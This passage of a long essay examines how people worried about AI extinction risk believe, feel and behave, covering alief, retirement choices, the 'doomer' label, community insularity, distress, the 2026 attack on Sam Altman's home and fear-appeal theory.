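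Some people may also avoid the subject. *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk* summarises a study in which the larger and more complex a problem seemed, the more likely people were to avoid learning about it and to trust the government to handle it. Avoidance might explain why many people never examine the risk argument, but it doesn't explain Harris's case well, since he had studied the argument and was trying to get others to do the same.

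Finally, people who say they accept the argument may not really believe it. An experiment could help to separate this from the other explanations. Researchers could recruit people who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 10% and give each of them one of several texts:

- A concrete account of how an AI could take control, with no new reason to think it likely. If the danger is too abstract, this should raise fear but leave the estimate unchanged.
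- A text that gives the same odds of extinction from an engineered virus. If science fiction has made AI entertaining, the virus should be more frightening.
- A text in which the AI kills only the people in the reader's own town. If scope neglect is the cause, this should be about as frightening as the death of everyone.

The virus text might frighten even people who don't really believe their own estimates, so the researchers would also need to test belief. They could offer a bet in which the believer receives money now and repays a larger sum later if humanity survives, since nobody could collect winnings after an extinction. If someone refused even very good terms, the researchers would have reason to doubt that she believed her stated 10%, although she might simply dislike debt.

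### Belief and alief

Philosophers have studied the opposite mismatch, in which people feel afraid without believing they are in danger. The main example in *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) is the Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold, or they would not step onto it. Yet a reporter saw one woman clutching the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other.

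Gendler calls the other state "alief", an automatic cluster of associations that typically includes a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, it consists of seeing a long drop, feeling afraid and preparing to retreat. A person's surroundings or thoughts set it off, whatever she believes.

Gendler argues that deception, doubt and forgetting don't explain such cases. The visitors aren't deceiving themselves or anyone else, because they readily say that the walkway is safe. They don't seem to doubt it either, just as someone who shrieks at a slime monster in a horror film doesn't leave the cinema relieved that it stayed on the screen. Nor have they forgotten what they believe. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend and searched her bag for her wallet to put it in, even as she explained that she had left the wallet at home.

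Harris's case is the reverse of the Skywalk, since he believes in the danger but does not feel a matching fear. Gendler's account extends fairly easily to AI, though she does not discuss it. Aliefs depend on what people see and what they associate with it. A data centre looks like a warehouse, and a chatbot is polite and helps with recipes. Someone could believe that the chatbot's successors may kill her and still have only comfortable, everyday associations with the chatbot.

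People can sometimes use aliefs deliberately. Gendler points out that setting a watch five minutes fast makes its owner hurry even though she knows the real time. The scent added to household gas serves the same kind of purpose, and the forum author was in effect asking for something similar for superintelligence.

Not all philosophers accept that alief exists. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, calls it a controversial new category and asks whether people believe what they sincerely endorse or what their actions and feelings suggest. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues for an account based on action. On such an account, someone who said superintelligence was dangerous but lived exactly like everyone else would, to that extent, not believe it.

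Even on Gendler's view, behaviour is evidence of belief. She judges what the Skywalk visitors believe by what they say when asked, how they would bet, what they infer from their other beliefs and how they behave overall. For people who worry about superintelligence, all of these are better evidence of belief than whether they look frightened.

### The sincerity test

Critics sometimes doubt that worriers mean what they say. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

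1. Anyone who believed that AI might well kill everyone soon would be frightened and would live very differently.
2. Worriers seem calm and live much as other people do.
3. So worriers do not really believe it.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it would show only that worriers are insincere or confused, not that the danger is unreal. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* gives a version of the first premise, suggesting that rational people who truly expected superintelligence soon would probably build bunkers, quit their jobs, join the cause, or do several of these.

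The first premise combines a claim about fear with a claim about behaviour. Harris is a counterexample to the claim about fear, unless he was wrong about his own beliefs. The claim about behaviour depends on how likely the person thinks the catastrophe is and on what would help. A bunker probably wouldn't help. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which drones kill the people who survive in bunkers. Quitting a job is also a poor plan for someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction, since she will most likely still need an income. Joining the effort to prevent the catastrophe makes more sense, and many worried people have done so.

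The second premise is false for some worriers. Clark told his audience that he was deeply afraid. Wennerberg describes members of the protest group Stop AI who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and others who lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland to work for the cause. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, thought the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming "more panicked". The impression of calm comes largely from technical reports, interviews and social media posts, where people can appear composed even if they are not calm in private.

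### Retirement savings and other plans

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they hold the view in its title. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he sees a more than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. He told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he does not save for retirement and has not paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for a decade. Centrum.cz's *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod* dates the interview to 21 October 2026.

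The account dates from Soares's time at Google, and Americans generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so the lack of payments is weak evidence on its own. His statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all is stronger evidence. If he remembers the timing correctly, he stopped years before ChatGPT or his book existed, so the decision is hard to dismiss as publicity.

Soha, a Vietnamese news site, objects that Soares would be safer continuing to save, because the money won't matter if AI kills everyone and he will regret having none if it doesn't. This ignores what he could do with the money in the meantime. A 50% chance of dying before retirement halves the expected value of each dollar saved, which gives a believer a reason to save less, though it may not be a reason to save nothing. If savings tripled in real value by retirement, a dollar put aside today would still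 be worth $1.50 on average. Soares must therefore think the risk before retirement is well above 50%, or have a better use for the money, or not have made the decision by this kind of calculation. In any of these cases, he has accepted that he will lack retirement savings if he turns out to be wrong.

Other people have changed their plans for different reasons. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into his 401(k) either, because he wanted access to his money in a disaster such as an armed conflict involving AI. His colleague Joshua Clymer had taken a gap year from Columbia University and did not expect to go back, partly to help prevent a catastrophe and partly because he expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades. The economist Anton Korinek and his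 wife Sharon were not saving for their children's college education, and had decided to take an expensive extra holiday.

Most of these decisions meant giving something up and were hard to reverse, so they are good evidence that the people believed something unusual about AI, but weaker evidence of what they believed. The Korineks doubted that their children would go to college at all, which does not require any belief about extinction. Mint also reports that Elon Musk considers retirement savings unnecessary because he expects AI and robots to create abundance. Someone could therefore have no retirement savings, like Soares, because they expect AI to go well.

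People who live differently because of AI don't necessarily seem more credible for it. Sharon Korinek told Marketplace that when she says her children won't go to college, "Most people look at us like we're crazy." Anyone who treats ordinary behaviour as insincere and unusual behaviour as crazy will dismiss worried people however they behave.

### Calm people in ordinary jobs

Most people who think the risk is serious presumably still go to work and pay their mortgages. Worriers have several replies to the charge that such people don't believe what they say, but each reply answers only part of the charge.

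One reply is that fear fades with repetition even if the belief stays the same, a process called habituation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes something similar in the public, which began using AI for work and school and "stopped talking about the end of the world". By September, many Americans were telling pollsters that they were concerned about human survival, so the silence did not show that they had stopped believing in the danger. If individual worriers habituate, their fear should be strong at first and then decline while their estimates of the danger stay high. Soares may be an example, since the introduction to *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) mentions that he mourned what he sees as humanity's possible lost future.

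When Yudkowsky began to think about future technologies, by contrast, he expected the greatest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He became worried only after working through the problems in much greater detail. If other worriers resemble him, some calm people may not have thought about the argument long enough to be afraid, and habituation would not explain their calm.

Another reply is that people who worry about superintelligence are showing professional restraint. Surgeons and pilots learn to stay composed in emergencies, and a researcher who panicked would do worse research. This could explain why they look calm in public, but not why Harris felt calm.

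Restraint also has a drawback, because people judge whether there is an emergency by watching others. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which smoke came into a room from under a door. When alone, 75% of people reported it, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. He argues that people who wonder why nobody is doing anything about an existential risk may be looking around in the same way, while trying to seem "poised and unflustered" themselves. If so, a worried person who stays composed to seem reasonable may reassure the people she wants to warn.

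The remaining reply is that one person's choices make little difference. An accountant who left her job over AI would lose her income and hardly change the chance of extinction, so she can believe in the danger and still stay. But this doesn't explain why she is unafraid, since passengers on a failing aircraft are terrified even though they can do nothing.

The reply is also weaker for people who work at AI companies, since they contribute to what they fear. They can answer that someone will build it anyway and that their own work makes it safer. Whether that is true depends on facts about the companies, such as whether their safety staff have any influence. Someone who sincerely believes it could still be wrong.

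### Wennerberg on the tone of warnings

The software writer Alex Wennerberg published his essay on 11 November 2026, the day after the AI Futures Project predicted that an AI able to match the work of a laboratory's researchers would arrive in 2027. He assumes that people who worry about superintelligence mean what they say, declines to judge whether they are right, and asks why they have so much trouble convincing others that they believe it.

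Wennerberg's answer is mostly about tone. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a long post that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. Wennerberg thinks dry qualifications obscured this warning. He finds the opposite fault in Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who in September put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, in a tone Wennerberg compares to someone sharing a fun fact. Stop AI's posters, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", at least make the point clearly.

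Wennerberg thinks that safety researchers have trained themselves to stay calm and that most people find this very strange. He writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed there was a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year. Neither of his examples describes a risk quite that severe. Hubinger's figure, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year, and Shlegeris's 20% includes disruption from wars and released bioweapons as well as death. A person could reasonably fear those risks less than the one Wennerberg imagines.

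Wennerberg also suspects that researchers enjoy the idea of apocalypse more than they admit, because it lets them imagine themselves as heroes in a glorious battle. Harris similarly remarked that the subject is fun, but he was describing his own feeling, while Wennerberg is guessing at feelings that he says others deny.

Wennerberg bases his argument on his own reaction, a reporter's question about Shlegeris's post, and the laughter of an audience at a book talk when he asked about existential risk activists. That audience had come to hear a critic of the technology industry who has dismissed apocalyptic scenarios as science fiction. Wennerberg did not survey readers about their reactions to different wordings. He says that nobody would doubt the sincerity of Stop AI's members, but he gives no evidence that the group persuades more people than the researchers do.

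Researchers could test the claim by giving readers the same estimate in a casual, heavily qualified or openly frightened tone. They should ask readers separately whether the writer believes the warning and whether the warning is true, because a frightened tone might convince readers that the writer is sincere but also make them doubt her judgement.

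## How people worried about AI see themselves

Wennerberg suspected that safety researchers privately see themselves as heroes in a glorious battle. Some of them do write like that. Others expect nobody to listen, try to estimate the risk without drama, or insist that they are ordinary people who happened to read something alarming. How worried people see themselves probably affects whom they address, what tone they take, and how they react when an audience laughs at them.

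### Holding a view and belonging to a group

A person can think AI poses a serious existential risk without belonging to any group of people who worry about it. Most of the Americans who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival have probably never met anyone who works on the problem. Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain* distinguishes Americans who expect AI to do some vague harm from members of the AI safety community, whose fears are "more detailed and dire". The community has no clear boundary, and the article compares it to a lump of play-doh.

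People can also belong to the community without having thought hard about its views. One writer in the field has warned that some participants in its courses and events may think AI risk is important without quite knowing why or having heard strong counterarguments.

A rough test of whether worry about AI is part of a person's identity is how much she would lose by changing her mind. Someone who merely holds the view would lose little, but a safety researcher in Berkeley might lose more. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes circles in which researchers live with, date and work alongside one another. Much of their funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Such a researcher may have excellent reasons for her view, but she also has reasons to keep it because of her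 friends, salary and home.

### Self-images in worriers' own writing

People worried about AI describe themselves most freely when they write for each other. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022; updated April 2023) compiles dozens of such texts for people distressed by alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend.

Yudkowsky comes closest to the unheeded prophet. In a partly joking 2022 post, he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had adopted a strategy of "death with dignity". He argued that humanity would probably fail, so readers should aim to behave well in the attempt, which they could still achieve. "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get," he wrote. A speaker who expects people to ignore his warning has little reason to think he explained it badly if they do.

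For a long time, people worried about AI were right to expect others to dismiss their concerns. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". That has changed, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains people for safety research, have risen roughly 20-fold in three years. Someone who formed their expectations in the 2000s may therefore still argue as if their audience finds the subject absurd, when many listeners are already uneasy.

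Some people worried about AI see themselves as responsible for the outcome. Yudkowsky calls this "heroic responsibility", meaning that someone who sees a problem stays responsible for how it turns out, even after following the rules or telling a superior. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, clearly enjoys the role. He writes that most people panic when they first think seriously about the danger, but part of him looks at a cliff with no clear path up and wants to climb it. He considers the problem "worthy" because it is terrifying.

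Wentworth openly says something close to what Wennerberg suspected. A person can also enjoy the challenge without enjoying the prospect of apocalypse, just as a surgeon can love difficult operations without wanting anyone to be ill. Scammell and DivineMango recommend texts on heroic responsibility to readers who feel helpless, but warn that others may "crumble" under the extra pressure.

Some people worried about AI see themselves as sober forecasters and distrust dramatic views of their own role. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he felt an "odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance" rather than excitement or an urge to run away. He advised readers to stay alert and put themselves in a position to help later, instead of rushing to do something. The blogger TurnTrout wrote "We do not live in a story" in a reply to Yudkowsky, objecting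 to the idea that worriers are characters in a tragedy.

The writer Justis applied the same attitude to personal decisions. He asked what a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse should feel like, and noted that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in a car crash and a 14% chance of dying of cancer. Someone thinking of having a child could reasonably worry a little about AI, much as she would about seat belts. Scammell and DivineMango note that the argument needs the chance of catastrophe to be fairly small, perhaps below 40%. It also applies only to life plans. A government can't treat a 2% chance of losing everyone as it treats road deaths, since a country recovers from road deaths.

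John Sherman presents himself as an ordinary citizen. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says he introduces himself as a Baltimore resident who "didn't know anything about AI" until a couple of years ago. He had worked in television and video production for decades when he came across an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, which predicted that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone. Sherman now runs a non-profit that explains the risk to the public. He presents his lack of special knowledge as a reason to listen to him, because if he can follow the argument, other people can too.

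The crowd at Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, looked less ordinary. It numbered between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. This is a reporter's impression of one afternoon, so it is only weak evidence of who joins groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI, or why.

One person can see themselves in several of these ways. Soares has written a book of dire predictions and a long series of essays on replacing guilt with better motives, and he spoke at the March protest.

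### The label "doomer"

Outsiders often call people worried about AI "doomers". One member of the community, who argued against the label, thought people applied it to themselves much less often. The main objection was that the label describes what kind of person someone is, rather than a belief they hold on the evidence they have and could revise. People tend to argue badly about anything that has become part of who they are. Labeling one camp also soon leads to a label for the other, and people can then judge a claim by which side it comes from.

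The word "doomer" is also vague. The same critic had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, then asked people at a party and heard several different definitions. Hubinger, whose estimate was over 10%, would be a doomer by some definitions but not others. A claim like "doomers want to ban AI" could be true or false depending on which definition the speaker had in mind.

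The critic preferred descriptions such as "people who assign 80+% to doom", and thought their length might be an advantage because it would discourage discussing people instead of arguments. The critic suggested "AI pessimist" as a shorter alternative, but that phrase would presumably become an identity too if people used it often enough. A protest movement also needs a short name by which its members can recognise each other, and it would struggle to recruit people using a description based on a probability estimate.

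Groups sometimes adopt an insult until it stops hurting. Members of the rationalist community, people interested in reasoning better, don't seem to mind when others call them "rats". Something similar has partly happened with "doom". Worriers ask each other for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and Scammell and DivineMango write affectionately about readers who are "particularly doomy". But joking about the word with friends is easier than accepting it from an opponent, and calling someone a "doomer" would turn an opinion into an identity even if it were meant kindly.

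The journalist Jasmine Sun studies the AI industry by attending its parties and conferences and interviewing researchers off the record. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that people in Silicon Valley who want faster development had made "doomer" into something close to a slur. The word suggests a pessimistic, passive person who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and stayed on the farm. People there admire founders whose companies sound reckless. Mechanize, for example, promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely has used the slogan "Cheat on everything".

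Sun thinks the label "doomer" does most of its harm by influencing people's career choices. Few people have the skills to build advanced AI, and many of them are young and impressionable. If caution looks low in status, some who would have worked on safety will work on making AI more powerful instead. She also described "doomer" as an extremely effective insult in Washington policy debates.

Sun considers technical safety research better protected from the stigma, partly because AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks. That could explain the apparent contradiction between the first of these claims and the growth in applications to MATS. If Sun is right, the label should do more damage to policy work and public campaigning, and comparing applications in those fields could show whether it does. The off-the-record interviews aren't enough to settle this, because nobody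 else can check who said what or how Sun chose the interviewees.

Her interviews suggest that the label "doomer" does not reliably identify who is worried. She asked researchers at leading AI companies what advice they would give an average 17-year-old. Almost none of them knew what to say, and most said it was a scary time and that few jobs might be left. Their colleagues would probably not call them doomers, because they were still building the technology.

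### Two studies from outside the community

The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents the AI safety community as sustaining itself by constantly reproducing a sense of urgency. Ahmed attributes much of this urgency to American fear that China will build AGI first.

Ahmed and several colleagues had earlier studied the field's "epistemic culture", the shared values and habits a group uses to decide what counts as knowledge. They examined its community building through web forums and career advice, its AI forecasting, its published safety research and its prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one community, whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge were closely linked.

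They illustrated this with an imaginary student who wants to use computer science ethically. She joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, plans her career around what she learns there and takes a job at a company that builds AI models. In her spare time she reads research from the same forums. Every step is reasonable, but she never has to persuade anyone who starts from different assumptions.

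A study of this kind can show how ideas spread and who supports the people spreading them, but it can't show whether the ideas are true, and it doesn't measure anyone's sense of urgency. If the community generated its own urgency, its members should become more alarmed even when nothing new had happened in AI. In a year as eventful as 2026, that would be hard to distinguish from a sensible response to the news.

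The claim about China fits some people worried about AI better than others. Someone who fears that an authoritarian state will build AGI first has a reason to want the United States to hurry, though according to the risk argument, that kind of competition is part of the danger. People who protest outside American AI companies are demanding a halt instead.

An anthropologist who presented her work at a 2018 symposium on AI and apocalypse paid more attention to feelings. She looked for incidents of fear, recorded their forms, and tried to explain them through the surrounding culture. Her example of hope was a two-day conference in Britain on using technology to improve human beings, where she joined in the discussions. About 50 to 60 people attended on the busier day, with roughly four men for every woman, and one speaker called for an end to all suffering. Her example of despair was the forum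 LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded and which she mostly read without posting. In a 2016 survey of its users, the average age was 28 and men outnumbered women by about five to one.

On LessWrong she focused on a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who had known it could exist but not helped create it. Merely reading the argument would therefore put a person at risk. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

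The anthropologist explained such fear with Mary Douglas's argument that people find things dirty or dangerous when they turn up in the wrong place, like soil on a dining table. She suggested that AI causes anxiety because people perceive a mind where they do not expect one. She also found anxiety behind the hopeful talk at the conference, since people who want to abolish suffering are usually distressed by how much of it there is now.

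That last observation helps correct the idea that enthusiasts are calm and worriers anxious. The evidence from LessWrong is harder to generalise. Someone who reads a forum without posting sees only what people chose to write, and users who were not bothered by the Basilisk had little reason to say so. The Basilisk also inspired an unusual fear, that of being punished for failing to help, which is not part of the risk argument. A person could find the Basilisk silly and still be afraid of superintelligence, as many worriers are.

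### Writing for each other

People worried about AI may misjudge the public because they judge by what persuaded them. According to Transformer, many of the field's leading researchers say they joined it because of Yudkowsky's essays, and even his long *Harry Potter* fan fiction. People who changed careers after reading hundreds of pages of careful argument could easily assume that others need more of the same. They work with people who reacted as they did and rarely meet those who stopped reading early.

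The field's publishing habits also favour insiders. Many researchers post their work on LessWrong, where discussion is quick and detailed. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must first win existing members' trust, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not submitting papers to ordinary machine-learning conferences: they were busy, they did not know how to write such papers, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

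At the March protest, one sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". It alluded to the words OpenAI's board used when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. People who follow the industry would have found the sign funny, but a passer-by would have learned almost nothing about superintelligence from it.

Some people worried about AI recognise faults in their own community. Transformer reports that when 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed about the community's mistakes, their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". Akshyae Singh, who runs a fellowship for people making videos about AI risk, said he could explain the danger to his parents, and criticised colleagues who regard talking to non-experts as an inconvenience.

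Self-image only partly explains the insularity, which was also a strategy. Many early worriers feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, and Bostrom's book, which took their ideas to a mass audience, did help to inspire the founding of OpenAI. Others still doubt that a mass movement would help. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. But Yudkowsky and Soares, after years of treating public persuasion as a distraction, have turned to it, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices.

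Sherman's story also counts against the idea that insiders' arguments persuade only insiders, since an article by Yudkowsky converted a television producer with no technical background. One convert doesn't show that the article worked well in general. To find out, researchers could ask people worried about AI to predict which of several messages would persuade a random sample of the public, then test the messages. If worried people project their own reactions onto others, they should overrate the texts that convinced them, and people outside the field should predict the results better.

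Embarrassment may also keep people from discussing their worries about AI with anyone but friends who already agree, so they never find out how strangers would respond. In an essay that Scammell and DivineMango recommend, the researcher Katja Grace advised people to practise voicing concerns that make them feel slightly foolish, and to respond to other people's odd-sounding worries with curiosity instead of laughter.

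### Distress and coping

A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described several patterns among them, changing names and details. One client, an engineer, left a company that worked on ageing because he expected AI either to kill everyone or to cure ageing anyway. He wondered whether he should still invest, exercise or floss. Another client's anxiety worsened when her own therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational.

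The other cases have less to do with extinction. One man lived far from others who worried about AI and felt that his family was polite but didn't understand him. A student worked on AI safety every waking moment and burned out without realising what was happening. A graduate was turned down by every organisation he applied to and reluctantly took an ordinary job to pay his bills. An academic found the arguments convincing but doubted herself whenever eminent scientists dismissed them.

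A therapist sees only people who seek help, so these cases can't show how common distress is among worriers. They do suggest that much of it would be familiar to people in other demanding careers. An aspiring doctor or actor might also feel lonely, overworked and rejected. This group's position is harder because they may believe that the work they can't get into is the only thing preventing human extinction.

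Scammell and DivineMango collected advice for people worried about AI, and some of it conflicts. *A Way to Be Okay*, from their list, tells readers to define success as having done the best they could with what they had. Extinction would still be a terrible loss, but it could not destroy the self-worth of someone who defined success this way. Soares seems to take the opposite view. "We will be measured only by what actually happens," he writes, since humanity either survives or doesn't, however hard anyone tried.

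The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. A person can choose what to do by asking what is most likely to help, and afterwards judge herself by whether she chose sensibly given what she knew. Soares himself thinks people should manage without guilt. Judging oneself by one's choices can still be harsh, because someone prone to guilt can nearly always think of something more she could have done. A person who is content with having tried may also stop checking whether her efforts achieve anything.

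Other advice concerns the feelings themselves. A writer named Valentine argued that alarm prepares the body to act within minutes, so anyone who feels it about a danger that rushing around can't solve is "living in a mental hallucination". That is a good reason to calm down, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A patient with a slow, fatal illness can't run away from it either, but she isn't hallucinating when she fears it. Yudkowsky has similarly defended sadness as a rational response to terrible things. TurnTrout replied, in effect, that rationality doesn't require anyone to feel sad about a grim forecast.

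Wording can matter even when the recommended behaviour is the same. Jeffrey Ladish disliked "death with dignity" because it reminded him of a terminally ill patient who has peacefully stopped fighting. He preferred "playing your outs", a card-game expression for looking for the few draws that could still win and playing as if one of them will come. He admitted that the two phrases didn't really differ in strategy, only in connotation. Anna Salamon warned against treating AI as an emergency that justifies exhausting oneself now, because the work will probably take years.

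The people who recommended these ideas presumably found them helpful, but a collection of personal favourites is not evidence that any of them relieves distress in general. Scammell and DivineMango tell readers that what suits one person may harm another, and direct anyone in crisis to a professional.

Anxiety about AI now reaches well beyond this community. In Coleman (2026), *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, says she now regularly discusses fears about AI at work, even with clients who don't work in tech. She says she has never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, describes "techistential dread", the dizzying uncertainty about whether a new technology will help people or harm them. Neither description separates fear of extinction from fear of losing a job or a sense of purpose, and a therapist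 may use "existential" for all of them. The descriptions also don't show how common such anxiety is, particularly since Thompson works where the industry is concentrated.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he attacked the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

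According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on the OpenAI CEO's home had incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning" when officers found him. The document called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) adds that he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

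He faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and attempting to destroy property with explosives. The second carries up to 20 years in prison. In state court, he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to eight charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had convicted him at that point, and the law presumes him innocent.

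Diamond Ward, the lawyer for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026) reports that she called the case a "property crime, at best", and accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's mental illness to win a billionaire's favour. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, rejects this and says the attack was targeted. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, although the defence was not seeking that in July.

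Over the previous couple of years, Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in *Dune*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer found that people in the AI world generally condemned the attack too, while many outsiders on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or cheered.

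The case for blaming extinction rhetoric is that if a few named executives are about to cause everyone's death, burning down a house could look like the lesser evil, and anyone who spreads the premise should expect somebody to eventually conclude this. Topky.sk's *Útok na šéfa OpenAI* reports that after the attack, Altman said fear and anxiety about AI were justified but asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics. He had been the target, and his company also stands to gain if its critics soften their language.

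However, the risk argument doesn't imply that violence is justified. Several companies and states are competing to build superintelligence, so killing one executive wouldn't stop the others, and it would make it easier to dismiss everyone who wants to stop them. Worriers who think this through have strong practical reasons against violence as well as moral ones. But a warning that reaches millions of people will reach some who don't think it through, so worriers have a reason to explain the case against violence explicitly.

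Transformer's article defends public warnings by comparing them with climate activism, in which people have described catastrophic stakes for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because climate change is gradual and billions of people contribute to it, whereas people worried about AI often describe a sudden catastrophe and trace it to a handful of companies with famous leaders.

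Even if the court accepted the defence's claim of psychosis, that would not settle the question either. The content of delusions often comes from the surrounding culture, so a man could turn violent because of illness and still choose his target because of what he had read. A single attack is also very little evidence of how often such warnings lead to violence.

A causal link would not automatically make worriers guilty either. If someone shouts "fire" and starts a stampede, whether they deserve blame depends on whether they had good reason to think the building was burning and whether a calmer announcement would have worked. Telling people to burn a building down is different from warning them that it is on fire. The Center for AI Safety had parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he called it the "proper reaction" to "walk to the labs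 across the country and burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down.

Some people think silence would be more dangerous than alarming talk. Sun points out that when factories brought in machines in the 20th century, unions could bargain over the terms, while most office workers facing AI have nobody to negotiate for them. She expects their anger to come out in other ways, including scattered violence that no organisation directs. Transformer's article similarly argues that political organising gives frustrated people something better to do. This may well be true of people angry about their jobs. It fits Moreno-Gama less well, because he had already found an organised, non-violent group that shared his fear, and if the charges are true, that did not stop him.

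*El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Moreno-Gama also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and prove that he meant what he said. Critics who doubt that people are really worried about AI because they live normal lives usually expect them to build bunkers or quit their jobs. But anyone who treats drastic behaviour as the proof of real belief is using the standard that, on the prosecutors' account, Moreno-Gama applied to himself.

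## Fear, hope and mixed messages

After the attack on his home, Sam Altman asked for calmer rhetoric about AI, but Wennerberg thinks many researchers already sound too calm to be believed. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and a few researchers have now tested frightening messages about AI.

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by making them afraid of a danger. Most also recommend a way to reduce the danger, such as getting vaccinated. Stop AI's poster "AI WILL KILL US ALL" doesn't recommend anything, which is a serious omission according to the leading theories of fear appeals.

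### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which tries to explain why the same frightening message makes some people act and others look away:

1. A person judges the threat, which depends on its severity (how bad it would be) and her susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to her). If the threat seems trivial, she ignores the message.
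2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges the recommended response. Response efficacy is her belief that it would work, and self-efficacy is her belief that she could carry it out.
3. If she believes both, she tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If her sense of efficacy is low, she tries to control her fear instead. She may then avoid the subject, reject the message or play down the threat, reactions listed in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*.

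A warning about superintelligence can easily fail because of the action it recommends, even if the reader accepts that the danger is severe and could kill her. If the author recommends an international treaty to halt development, the reader may doubt that countries would obey it or that she could help bring it about. The model predicts that she will then put the article down, make a joke of it or decide that the author is a crank.

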